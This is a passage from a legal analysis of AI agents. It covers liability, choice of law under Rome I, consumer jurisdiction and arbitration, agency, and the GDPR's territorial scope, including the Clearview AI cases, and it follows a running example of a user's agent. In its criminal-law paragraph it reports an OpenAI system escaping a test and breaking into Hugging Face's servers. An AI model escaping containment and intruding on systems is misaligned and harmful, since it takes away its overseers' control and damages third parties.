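In a California civil suit, the zone company could not defend itself by saying that the model did something nobody told it to do. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which the governor signed in October 2025, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Those three verbs are broad enough to include the model supplier, the zone company and Ana. A press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), cites cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm as the background to the law.

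The statute mainly prevents a defendant from treating an AI's autonomy as an excuse in itself, and it does not determine who the defendant should be. Defendants may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A good lawyer will therefore replace "the AI did it" with "nobody could have foreseen this". The new section probably changes less than its wording suggests, because California's negligence law already made people answer for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of the bill.

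Article 10 of the Model Law has a similar rule for contracts. A party that breaks a legal rule is not excused solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. The guide extends this to breaches of contract and of privacy and consumer laws.

The British regulators in the DRCF, who cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications, regard AI agents as already falling under their existing regimes, so they needed no new statute. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how those regimes apply to personal AI agents. A joint letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

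The first big test came eight days later, when Meta launched Muse in Britain. The CMA (2026), the competition and consumer regulator, said that under consumer law suppliers must understand the risks of their agents and act on them, and that their terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after the CMA raised the matter. A supplier selling to British consumers therefore can't hide a clause in its small print that makes them responsible for every mistake, though this doesn't decide who bought the bicycle.

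Criminal law is less settled, because most serious offences require intent. After an OpenAI system escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, legal experts told AP that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden (*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). The head of the FBI suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. That is a negligence argument, which suits a civil claim much better than a prosecution for hacking.

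### Holding a user to what she could not foresee

There is a good case against holding Ana responsible. The tool rule made sense because the person with the tool controlled it. A manufacturer that programs its computer to reorder parts knows what the computer will do and can change it. Ana can't inspect or test the model, and she had already taken the only precaution she could by setting a limit. The CMA accepts that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and what can go wrong. The zone company could have blocked any payment above €300 with a few lines of ordinary code. To reduce purchases that exceed a user's limit, such as the €900 bicycle, the law should put the cost on the company.

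That argument is convincing between Ana and the zone company, but much weaker between Ana and the shop. The shop knew less than either of them, since it had no part in choosing the agent and never saw the limit. If users could disown any purchase that surprised them, sellers would have good reason to refuse orders from agents or to require a human to confirm each one, which would make agents much less useful. UNCITRAL's arrangement, which binds the user to the seller but preserves her claims against the provider, seems better.

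The law can pass a loss on to the provider, however, only if the provider is worth suing. Ana's €600 claim is against a company with no staff or assets outside Próspera, so she may have to bear the loss herself. Businesses can protect themselves better by agreeing in advance who bears the loss from which errors. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Ben could negotiate something similar with his regular suppliers, but Ana has only the terms the zone company offers her.

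Neither the 1999 Act nor the Model Law settles who is responsible to the stranger in Chicago for the call. The Act applies only between people who have agreed to deal electronically, and the Model Law applies only to forming and performing contracts. UNCITRAL suggests that its principles may guide courts outside contract, but a court could reasonably give more weight to control in those cases. Ana chose to have the agent call him. If the company's software used a synthetic voice and recorded the conversation by default, the company made those choices, and she may not have known about either.

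## Which law governs the contracts an agent makes

In the running example, Ana made a contract with the zone company when she subscribed and accepted its terms (act 1). She made a second with the shop in Manchester when her agent ordered a bicycle (act 2), provided that the agent's order counts as her own. Different laws may govern the two contracts, and courts in Madrid and Manchester use separate sets of rules to decide which law governs each.

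A Spanish judge would begin with *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I. Courts in every EU country except Denmark use it to determine which country's law applies to a contract. The applicable law can be that of a non-EU country, so the judge may have to apply the law of Honduras or of one of its zones.

### The law named in the terms of service

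Article 3 of Rome I lets the parties to a contract choose the law that governs it. Ana clicked "agree" on the zone company's terms, which name the law of Próspera. Próspera isn't a country, but article 22 treats part of a state as a country if it has its own contract rules. That article is also why parties can choose English law, even though England is only part of the United Kingdom.

The Honduran Supreme Court's 2024 ruling makes the choice of Próspera's law less secure. If the zone's framework never had legal force, its contract rules probably didn't either. A Spanish judge might read the clause as a choice of Honduran law, or might treat the zone's rules as terms that the parties wrote into their contract, because the preamble to Rome I permits them to incorporate "a non-State body of law". In the second case, some country's law would still have to govern the contract as a whole.

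If the terms named no law, article 4 would apply the law of the provider's habitual residence to a contract for services. A company's habitual residence is its place of central administration. The zone company has all its staff in Próspera, so the default points there too. If a founder registered a company in Próspera but ran it from a flat in Berlin, German law would govern its service contracts by default. A court can depart from the default if the contract has a manifestly closer connection with another country.

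For a business customer, the choice of law in the contract usually settles the question. Ben is in Toronto, so an Ontario court would apply Canadian rules instead of Rome I, but those rules also generally respect a choice of law that businesses make in good faith.

Ana is a consumer, which under article 6 means a natural person who makes a contract for a purpose outside her trade or profession. If the company pursues its business in Spain, or "by any means" directs it there, and the subscription falls within that business, Spanish law governs unless the parties choose another law. They may choose the law of Próspera, but that choice cannot deprive Ana of the protection of Spanish rules that the parties cannot exclude by agreement.

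Ana is claiming €600 from the zone company for ignoring her €300 limit. The company's terms might cap its liability at one month's subscription, and the law of Próspera might allow this. But Spanish consumer law treats clauses that take away a consumer's remedies for a breach as unfair, so a Spanish court could disregard the cap. The law of Próspera would still govern whatever the Spanish protective rules don't cover, such as how to interpret an ambiguous sentence in the terms.

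The company might invoke an exception in article 6 for services supplied exclusively outside the consumer's country. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Contracts (PIL)* (Max-EuP 2012) gives hotel bookings and language courses abroad as examples. An AI agent running on American servers does not fit well with those, because Ana uses it from her phone in Madrid. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) refused to apply the exception to services that a business supplied at a distance to consumers in their own country.

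A badly drafted clause can leave the company worse off than no clause. An Austrian consumer association sued Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, which sold to Austrian consumers on terms that chose Luxembourg law. Mondaq's *ECJ rules on fairness of standard choice of law clauses* reports that the CJEU held in 2016 that such a clause is unfair if it fails to tell consumers that they keep the mandatory protection of their home law. An unfair term does not bind a consumer. If the zone company's terms say only that the law of Próspera governs everything, a Spanish court could strike out the clause and apply Spanish law to the whole subscription. Adding a sentence that tells Ana she keeps her rights under Spanish law would probably save the clause. The Amazon case concerned the law of another EU country, but a consumer is even less likely to know how the law of a Honduran zone relates to her own.

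### When a company directs its business at a country

Ana's protection therefore depends on whether the zone company "directs" its business to Spain. Rome I does not define the word. The leading judgment, the CJEU's *Peter Pammer v Reederei Karl Schlüter GmbH & Co KG* (2010), decided two cases together.

Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, found a freighter voyage from Trieste to the Far East on a German agency's website and booked it by post. He refused to board because he thought the ship did not match its description, and he sued in Austria for the rest of his money. In the other case, Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, found the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria on its website and booked by email. He left without paying a bill of about €5,000, and the hotel sued him in Austria. Both cases depended on whether the business had directed its activity to the customer's country.

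The CJEU rejected the idea that a website directs business everywhere just because people everywhere can open it. The trader must have shown, before it made any contract with the consumer, that it was "minded to conclude a contract" with consumers in her country. Naming that country as one it serves is clear evidence. The judgment also gives a list of other signs, which is not exhaustive and which courts may weigh in combination:

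- The business is international by nature, as some tourism is.
- The site gives routes to the trader's premises from other EU countries.
- It offers a language or currency other than those generally used in the trader's own country, and customers can book in that language.
- It gives telephone numbers with an international code.
- The trader pays a search engine to bring in consumers from other EU countries.
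- It uses a domain other than its own country's, such as ".com".
- It mentions customers from several countries, for example by publishing their reviews.

An email address, a postal address or a telephone number without an international code does not show that a site targets customers abroad, since local customers need those details too. It also matters little whether customers can complete a contract on the site.

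A zone company that advertises in Madrid and quotes prices in euros is directing its business to Spain. Under the 2010 judgment, a site in Spanish is no sign that the company is looking for customers in Spain, because Spanish is also the language of Honduras. *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggests otherwise. It covers settling consumer disputes out of court, but it uses the same concept of directing and counts any language or currency generally used in the consumer's country. It also counts customer service in that language and the availability of an app in the national app store. The app store matters most for an agent service, because developers can usually choose the countries in which an app appears. A company that offers its app in the Spanish store will find it hard to argue that it was not seeking Spanish customers.

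Ana does not have to show that any of this persuaded her to subscribe. In *Emrek*, a buyer in Germany sued a French seller whose website gave both French and German telephone numbers, according to the University of Aberdeen's summary. The blog Conflict of Laws reports that the buyer had never seen the site before the contract. The CJEU held that he could still sue in Germany. The rule's text requires no causal link between the trader's advertising and the contract, and the Court saw no reason to add an unwritten condition, since the rule is meant to protect consumers. WLR Daily's *Emrek v Sabranovic* (2013) reports that such a link, where it exists, is evidence that the contract falls within the activity the trader directed at the consumer's country.

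*Emrek* and the 2010 judgment concerned which court may hear a case, but *Emrek* probably extends to applicable law too. Article 6 of Rome I does not require a causal link, and under recital 24 courts should interpret "directing" consistently in both regulations. A well-advised trader would contest this, because recital 25 provides for consumer protection if the contract "is concluded as a result of such activities", which seems to require a causal link.

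A more practical objection is that the test is impossible for a consumer to assess, especially online, as Andreas Bucher wrote in a comment under EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* (2026), a post on a blog of private international lawyers. That seems right for borderline cases. Ana, for example, can't tell whether the company paid for search advertising in Spain. A company can at least make its own position clear. Baker McKenzie advises businesses to keep out consumers from countries whose law they have not checked, for example by limiting which credit cards they accept, but the zone company accepted Ana's Spanish card.

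### Suing at home, and arbitration in the zone

If the zone company directs its business to Spain, Ana can also sue it there. *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Brussels I, uses the same test for consumer contracts as Rome I. Article 18 lets a consumer sue where she lives "regardless of the domicile of the other party", which covers a company in Honduras. The company may sue Ana only in Spain. Under article 19, a clause that sends disputes to another court has very little effect unless the parties agreed to it after the dispute arose or it gives the consumer more courts to choose from, so Ana can ignore a clause naming the courts of Próspera.

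Most other claimants don't have this advantage against companies outside the EU, because whether they can sue depends on national rules, which differ. According to Conflict of Laws (2026), the European Commission has identified this as an uneven playing field and has raised the possibility of simplifying the consumer rules. In September, the Commission opened a public consultation on revising Brussels I (Celis 2026, *Public consultation on jurisdiction rules and recognition and enforcement of judgments*). A revision could help a Spanish firm sue the zone company and might change the details of Ana's rights.

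The zone company could try to avoid courts with a clause sending every dispute to arbitrators in Próspera. Neither regulation decides whether such a clause is valid, because Rome I excludes arbitration agreements and Brussels I excludes arbitration. The main treaty on arbitration, the New York Convention of 1958, generally requires courts to send the parties to arbitration if they agreed to it, unless the agreement is void.

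The arbitration clause is almost certainly void for Ana. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms says that terms forcing consumers into arbitration outside the ordinary legal framework may be unfair. Spanish law goes further and generally voids an arbitration clause that a consumer accepted before the dispute arose, except for official schemes. Ana could also still challenge the clause after taking part in an arbitration. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), a Spanish customer of a mobile phone company argued her case before an arbitrator and lost. The CJEU held that a Spanish court had to annul the award if the clause was unfair, even though she had not objected to it during the arbitration.

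The out-of-court schemes under the 2025 directive are voluntary. The directive opens them to traders outside the EU that direct business there, because such traders account for at least two in five online purchases by EU consumers. A country may first require both sides to accept its own law. Joining the Spanish scheme could therefore mean accepting Spanish law, which gives a zone company that wants to avoid that law little reason to join. EU countries have until March 2028 to put the changes into effect.

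Courts elsewhere might enforce the clause. American courts enforce most consumer arbitration clauses under a 1925 federal statute, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the statute overrode a California rule against clauses that bar consumers from suing as a group. If Ana lived in Chicago, she would probably have to arbitrate. Ben's position is between the two. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause that required an Ontario delivery driver to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about $14,500 to begin. Ben runs a business and may have more bargaining power than a driver, but he also had no chance to negotiate the zone company's terms. If the fee to begin a case in Próspera were many times what he pays for the service, he could make the same argument as the driver.

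### The bicycle

If Ana sued the Manchester shop in England, the court would use the United Kingdom's version of *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which the country kept after Brexit with amendments. The relevant rules are the same as in the EU version. If neither side chose a law, the law of the seller's habitual residence governs a sale of goods, so English law governs the bicycle sale. English law also governs the sale if the shop's terms specify it.

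The consumer rule is again an exception. If the shop directs its business to Spain, Ana keeps the protection of Spanish law. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) describe the reverse case, in which a foreign trader directs its business to consumers in the United Kingdom. Ana can cancel within 14 days under either law, but other rights differ. If the bicycle's frame cracks after eighteen months, the shop would have to prove under Spanish law that the frame was sound on delivery, because defects that appear within two years are presumed to have been there from the start. In England the presumption lasts only six months, so Ana would have to prove that the frame was faulty when she received it.

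Ana asked only for a bicycle, and the agent may have compared forty shops in ten countries before ordering from the one in Manchester. The shop can argue that it did nothing to attract her. Rutgers, writing about the Amazon case, explains that article 6 protects only the "passive" consumer, whom the business has addressed in her home country. A consumer who uses software to search shops around the world does not seem passive.

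The test concerns what the shop did before the sale, so whether Ana was passive matters less than it seems. If the shop sells in pounds on a ".co.uk" site and delivers only within Britain, it has not directed its business to Spain. English law then applies, even if the agent found a courier to take the bicycle to Madrid. If the shop lists Spain among its delivery countries and shows prices in euros, it has directed its business there. Under *Emrek*, it is then irrelevant how Ana's order came about. The buyer in that case, like Ana, had not seen the seller's website.

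An agent's search can therefore neither create targeting nor cancel it. Three features of shopping by software could still make the facts harder to judge:

- **The wrong country.** The agent's browser may run on an American server, so the shop's site may show it dollars and American delivery options. The shop may think it is dealing with an American until the Madrid address appears at checkout. Courts should look at what the shop offers to people in Spain, not at what it happened to show the agent.
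- **Catalogues for machines.** A shop may publish its stock in a form that agents can read and order from. An open catalogue resembles a website that anyone can open, which is not enough. One that lists Spain as a delivery country names the country, which is strong evidence.
- **Commissions.** A shop might pay an agent service to recommend its bicycles. In Pammer's case, the CJEU held that a trader can direct its business through another company's website if that company acts on its behalf, and told the national court to check whether the trader knew, or should have known, of the intermediary's international business. A shop that pays the zone company for orders from Spain could be directing its business to Spain through Ana's own agent.

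No court appears to have decided a case like the last one. In such a case, the agent service would be working for both sides of the sale, which would raise doubts about more than which law applies.

### Why the servers don't count

The zone company's model and servers are in the United States, but this makes no difference under Rome I or Brussels I. Under Rome I, a company's habitual residence is the place of its central administration, unless it made the contract through a branch, in which case the place of the branch counts. The company's opponents might therefore call the American servers a branch. In 1978 the European Court described a branch as a lasting place of business with its own management, equipped to negotiate with customers so that they needn't deal with head office. Servers running an AI agent can negotiate, but they have no management, so they are not a branch.

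For contracts between businesses, article 6 of the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications presumes that a business is where it says it is, unless another party shows that it has no place of business there. A location is not a place of business merely because a party keeps the equipment for its information system there, or because other people can access the system from there. Using a national domain name or email address does not by itself create a presumption that the business is in that country. Honduras is a party to the convention, but most large economies are not.

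The rule on domain names concerns where a company has an office, so it doesn't contradict the CJEU's list of signs that a company is seeking customers in a country. A ".es" address is some evidence that a company wants Spanish customers, but almost none that it has an office in Spain. Ignoring servers makes sense because they are easy to move, and the law governing the zone company's contracts with Ana and Ben should not change whenever the company moves its servers.

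### Whether the agent could bind Ana

The analysis of the bicycle sale assumed that the order was legally Ana's. Rules on automated contracts usually make it hers, but they differ between countries, so a court may first need to choose which country's law to apply to that question too.

If the agent is only a tool, Rome I determines which law governs the contract. Under Article 10, the law that would govern the contract if it were valid also decides whether the contract exists. For the bicycle, that would usually be English law. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* (2026) that a party may "always" invoke its own law to deny that it made a binding contract, and gives the example of an AI system that orders parts abroad from a seller whose home law does not recognise orders from autonomous systems. The exception in Rome I is narrower. Ana could rely on Spanish law to show that she did not consent,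 but only if it would be unreasonable to judge her conduct by English law. She gave the agent her card and told it to buy a bicycle, so she would probably fail.

The governing law is harder to determine if a court regards the zone company as Ana's agent in the legal sense, because it promised to buy things for her. Article 1 of Rome I excludes the question of whether an agent can bind its principal to a third party. The Commission proposed a rule for this in 2005, but the final regulation left it out. Each country has therefore kept its own rule, and these rules lead to different results.

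Only Argentina, France, the Netherlands and Portugal are parties to the 1978 Hague Convention on the Law Applicable to Agency. Under article 11, the law of the agent's place of business generally determines whether it had authority to bind the principal. In some cases the law of the place where the agent acted applies instead, for example if the other party to the contract is established there. But under article 13, an agent that communicates from one country to another counts as having acted where it is established. The zone company would therefore count as having acted in Próspera, even though it ordered from a shop in Manchester. If Ana lived in Lyon and the dispute came before a French court, the law of Próspera would determine whether she had to pay the shop.

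This is a strange result for the shop, which may never have heard of Próspera. The drafters had in mind commercial agents, whose customers normally know whom they are dealing with and where. An outsider who deals with a human agent in Paris can expect French law to apply, but one who receives an online order from software has no such clue, and in Próspera's case the law it would have to consult may never have been valid. The convention lets the principal and the other party agree in writing on another law, so a shop could protect itself by putting a choice-of-law clause in its terms, if the buyer expressly accepted it.

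Spain is not a party, and its Civil Code applies the law of the country where the agent exercises its powers, unless the parties have expressly chosen another. The code doesn't specify where software exercises its powers when a company in Honduras runs it on American servers to order from an English website. England is the most sensible answer, since the order takes effect there. English courts have generally applied the law of the contract the agent was trying to make, at least to apparent authority, and that also leads to English law here.

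Courts in many American states follow the *Second Restatement of Conflict of Laws* (1971), a treatise by the American Law Institute that is separate from the Restatement of foreign relations law. If the parties haven't chosen a law, section 188 applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. Courts consider the places of contracting, negotiation and performance, the location of the subject matter, and where the parties live or do business. They weigh these factors by importance, so two courts could apply different laws to the same subscription.

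Under section 187, a court generally respects the parties' choice of law. It can refuse if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the contract and there was no other reasonable basis for the choice. It can also refuse if the chosen law would be contrary to a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would otherwise apply. If Ana lived in Chicago, the zone company's presence in Próspera would satisfy the relationship test. She would then have to identify a fundamental policy of Illinois that Próspera's law contradicted on the issue in dispute, such as the cap on liability. Under Rome I she would not need to show that a protective rule was fundamental, only that the parties could not contract out of it. The American test gives consumers less certainty, but it can protect parties that article 6 excludes, including small businesses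 such as Ben's.

For agency, section 292 of the Restatement again uses the most significant relationship test, but adds a more definite rule. The principal is bound if she would be bound under the law of the place where the agent dealt with the other party, provided that she had authorised the agent to act there or had led the other party reasonably to believe so. Ana put no geographical limit on her agent's search, so a court could well find that she had authorised it to buy in England. The shop could then rely on English law without knowing anything about Próspera, so this rule suits online orders better than the Hague Convention's.

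## Privacy law: where the people whose data are used live

Ana and the zone company could try to choose the law that governs their contract, but they can't choose their privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers the processing of personal data, meaning almost anything one can do with information about an identifiable person. An agent that reads an inbox, fills in an order form or copies a page of profiles processes personal data. Whether the GDPR applies to it usually depends on article 3, which sets the regulation's territorial scope. After Brexit, the United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, whose article 3 protects people in the UK in the same way.

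### The three tests in article 3

Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. An establishment requires a stable arrangement and real activity, but both can be minimal. In *Weltimmo* (2015), the CJEU accepted that a single representative in Hungary could be enough for a Slovak company that ran property websites there. An employee's presence in the EU is not enough on its own, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*, because the processing must also be in the context of the establishment's activities.

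This test does not depend on where the people whose data are used live. If the zone company's founder ran the business from a flat in Berlin, the GDPR would probably cover what the service does with the email addresses of Ben's 200 recipients in Sydney. But all of the company's staff are in Próspera, so it does not meet the test.

Renting a server in the EU does not create an establishment there. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced covered foreign companies that used equipment in an EU country, but the GDPR dropped that rule. A cloud host in the EU has duties of its own, but its foreign customer does not come under the GDPR just by hiring it.

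Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers companies that have no establishment in the EU but process data about people there. It applies in two situations. The first is when the processing relates to offering those people goods or services, whether or not they pay. The company must have meant to serve people in the EU, according to the recital quoted in Privacy World's *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion*. This is very close to the "directing" test for consumer contracts, and the same evidence counts. The people must be in the EU when the company makes the offer, but they need not be citizens or residents.

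In the other situation, the processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the EU, even if the company offers them nothing. The regulation does not define monitoring, but under Recital 24 the question is whether someone tracks people on the internet, including the potential later use of profiling techniques, particularly to take decisions about them or to predict their preferences and behaviour. *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2019) explains how the European Data Protection Board, on which the EU's national privacy authorities sit, reads the article. The law firm Harneys reports that the board does not treat every online collection of data about people in the EU as monitoring, since the word implies that the company has a specific purpose in mind.

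Inside Privacy notes that the tests apply to each processing activity, not to the company as a whole. The GDPR can therefore cover the zone company's handling of Ana's account but not its recording of a stranger in Chicago.

### Who is the controller when an agent acts

Under the GDPR, the controller decides how to use the data and has to justify that use, inform people about it and answer their requests. The processor mainly has to follow the controller's instructions and keep the data secure.

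The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide by the Spanish data protection authority, recommends asking who would have which role if the work were done without AI. If Ben hired a researcher in Toronto to compile a list of candidates, Ben's firm would be the controller, and it is still the controller when an agent compiles the list. The guide then sorts the other parties by what they do with the data:

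- A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is a processor, to the extent that it handles personal data for its customer's purposes.
- A supplier that receives personal data along the way, such as the company that runs the language model, is also a processor.
- An organisation whose records the agent consults is normally a controller in its own right.
- A service that only gives the agent general information, such as opening hours, and can't link the request to a user has no role at all.

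On this analysis, the zone company is Ben's processor, and its American model supplier is a processor further down the chain. If the zone company uses the profiles for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use under article 28 of the GDPR.

A British tribunal reasoned differently in 2023 about Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. It found that Clearview was a joint controller of its clients' searches because its terms allowed only uses it approved of, and because both Clearview and its clients determined how the searches worked. Read broadly, the first reason would make every agent service whose terms forbid harassment or fraud a joint controller, and a service with no rules would be better off. That seems a bad result, and the Spanish approach avoids it by focusing on whose purposes the processing serves.

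The AEPD also warns that an agent might give consent on its user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack, creating relationships with companies the user has never heard of. For example, Ana's agent may accept the cookie banners of forty shops while it looks for a bicycle. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and the agent's click probably doesn't meet that standard if Ana never saw the request.

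British guidance is less definite. The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, published a report on agents in January 2026 but explicitly said that it is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and counts the division of roles along the supply chain as one of the new risks.

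### Purely personal use

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity, so Ana's agent can read her mail and keep her friends' addresses without making her a controller with legal duties.

The CJEU reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who put information about her colleagues on a public web page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it did not cover a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Ana is probably exempt if she keeps the recording of the Chicago call to herself, but probably not if she posts it online. In that case, the GDPR could protect the stranger in Chicago against her, because Ana lives in Madrid.

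The GDPR's household exemption covers Ana but not her supplier. According to recital 18, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal activities. It is unclear which of the two the zone company is when it carries out her private errands. It acts on her instructions, like a processor, but nobody above it has a controller's duties. The AEPD expressly leaves domestic use out of its guide, so Spanish companies have the least help with the most common use of a consumer agent.

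### Ana's own data

Article 3 easily covers Ana's case, because the evidence that the zone company directs its business to Spain also shows that it offers her a service in the EU. The company is the controller at least for her account, her payments and anything it keeps for its own purposes, such as logs of her conversations.

She can ask for a copy of her data or, in many cases, its deletion, and the company must normally answer within a month. If it doesn't, she can complain to the AEPD or sue in Spain, which article 79 allows even if the company has no office in the EU. The fine for breaching her rights can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

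### Clearview AI

The monitoring test is harder, and the leading case on it is a long dispute between Clearview AI and Europe's privacy authorities. Clearview's programs crawl public websites and copy every photograph they find. Its software turns each face into a string of numbers and stores similar faces close together. A client, typically a police force, uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 similar pictures with links to their sources. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day, according to findings quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

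Clearview is incorporated in Delaware and has no office in Europe. Clients in Britain made 721 searches during a trial that ended in March 2020, but by 2022 its customers were in the United States and other countries outside Europe. It offered nothing to the people in the photographs. Only the monitoring test could bring it under European law, and five authorities decided that it did and fined it:

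| Country | Date | Fine | Further penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million in 2023, for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 (announced) | €30.5 million | up to €5.1 million for continued breaches |

The fines and the French penalty come to about €105 million, and no authority is known to have collected any of it. Clearview's chief lawyer called the Dutch decision unenforceable. Foreign regulators have difficulty collecting fines from a company whose assets are all in the United States. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. In *60 miliard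 tváří*, Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR, one that has so far gone badly.

Authorities have found it easier to reach Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service.

Clearview can exclude a place when it decides to. In May 2022, two weeks before the British fine, it settled a case in Illinois, whose law on face scans and other biometric data lets individuals sue. It then blocked photographs taken in Illinois from searches and stopped analysing images from websites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their addresses. The block must have missed many photographs, since only about 2% of the images carried location data. American claimants have also had difficulty in their cases against the company. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a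 federal appeals court vacated a class settlement with Clearview, calling the benefits "meager".

#### The 2023 ruling

Clearview appealed against the British fine. The First-tier Tribunal began by considering whether the ICO had any power over the company.

The tribunal sided with the ICO on territorial scope. It said that a description of behaviour will include a verb, so a person's height or date of birth is not behaviour, but where she is, what she has written and what work she does are. A police force that uses Clearview to find out such things is monitoring behaviour, and a single search can be enough. The tribunal did not think Clearview itself monitored anyone, since sorting faces by their geometry reveals nothing about behaviour. But Clearview's processing was so closely connected with its clients' monitoring that it was "related to" that monitoring, which is all article 3 requires.

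Clearview won anyway, under a separate rule on subject matter that excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law" from the GDPR. In October 2023 the tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction, reasoning that the work of foreign police and security agencies falls outside that scope and that Clearview's processing for them therefore does too.

#### The 2025 ruling

Three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed that result on 6 October 2025. They read the exclusion as covering only matters that the EU's member states have kept for themselves, not foreign states or the private companies that serve them. Clearview did not claim to be exercising a state's powers, and the judges found no reasoning in the 2023 decision for extending its clients' position to the company.

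The judges also went further than the earlier tribunal and held that Clearview itself monitors people. The ICO's lawyers had argued that a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever watches the recording, because the recording is there in case someone needs it. The judges accepted this and relied on the fact that Clearview had sorted its material by person before any client ran a search. Its entry on one man included pictures of him with a child, smoking, at the wheel of a car and with a handgun in his belt, as well as police mugshots.

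The judges added that a company whose processing relates to someone else's monitoring is covered even if it does no monitoring of its own. Clearview had three main objections to this:

- **Consistency.** The words "related to" also introduce the offering test, which catches only the company that makes the offer. The judges replied that the relationship could differ between the two tests.
- **Restraint abroad.** Clearview argued that courts should read laws narrowly when they reach foreign companies. Its counsel accepted that on an ordinary reading of the words the company would be in "grave difficulty". The judges saw no need for a narrow reading, because article 3 is expressly about processing by companies abroad.
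- **Uncertainty.** A foreign company can't know what its clients do with the results. The judges pointed to Clearview's own marketing, which sold the service as a tool for investigating people.

The last objection is stronger for a general-purpose agent service than it was for Clearview, because the zone company doesn't sell its agent as a way to investigate people and most of its users never use it for that. But its software carries out each task itself and so receives the instructions, whereas Clearview never saw its users' instructions.

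#### The appeal

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the rules and whether the fine should stand. Clearview got permission on 19 December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

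*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists Clearview's three grounds, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, denies that its processing "relates to" its clients' monitoring, and argues that work for foreign states is exempt in any case. According to the charity, Clearview has to win on the first ground to win at all, because its own monitoring would be enough to bring it under the law. Clearview says an order to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

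### The Lyon profiles

Ben's agent collected the public profiles of people in Lyon and ranked them for a job. Neither his firm in Toronto nor the zone company has an establishment in the EU.

In an example from the EDPB, a Monaco company that runs the payroll of staff living in France and Italy is not offering them a service. A search for candidates is no closer to offering one, although one could argue that a possible job is something offered to the candidates. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a case about articles on an American website, the English Court of Appeal assumed that the people whose data a company uses need not be the people to whom it offers something. That doesn't change the result here, because the service Ben uses was offered to him in Canada.

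The GDPR therefore applies only if Ben is monitoring the people in Lyon. He can reasonably argue that he isn't. His agent looked at each profile only once, and the people wrote the profiles themselves, many hoping that an employer would read them. A degree or a job title also describes a person more than her behavior.

The arguments for treating an agent's search for candidates as monitoring are stronger. Recital 24 mentions profiling in order to take decisions about a person, and ranking candidates is a clear example. The First-tier Tribunal counted employment and published writing as behaviour, and accepted that one search could be monitoring. In *Soriano*, the court thought it arguable that collecting material about a person online and analysing it for an article was monitoring.

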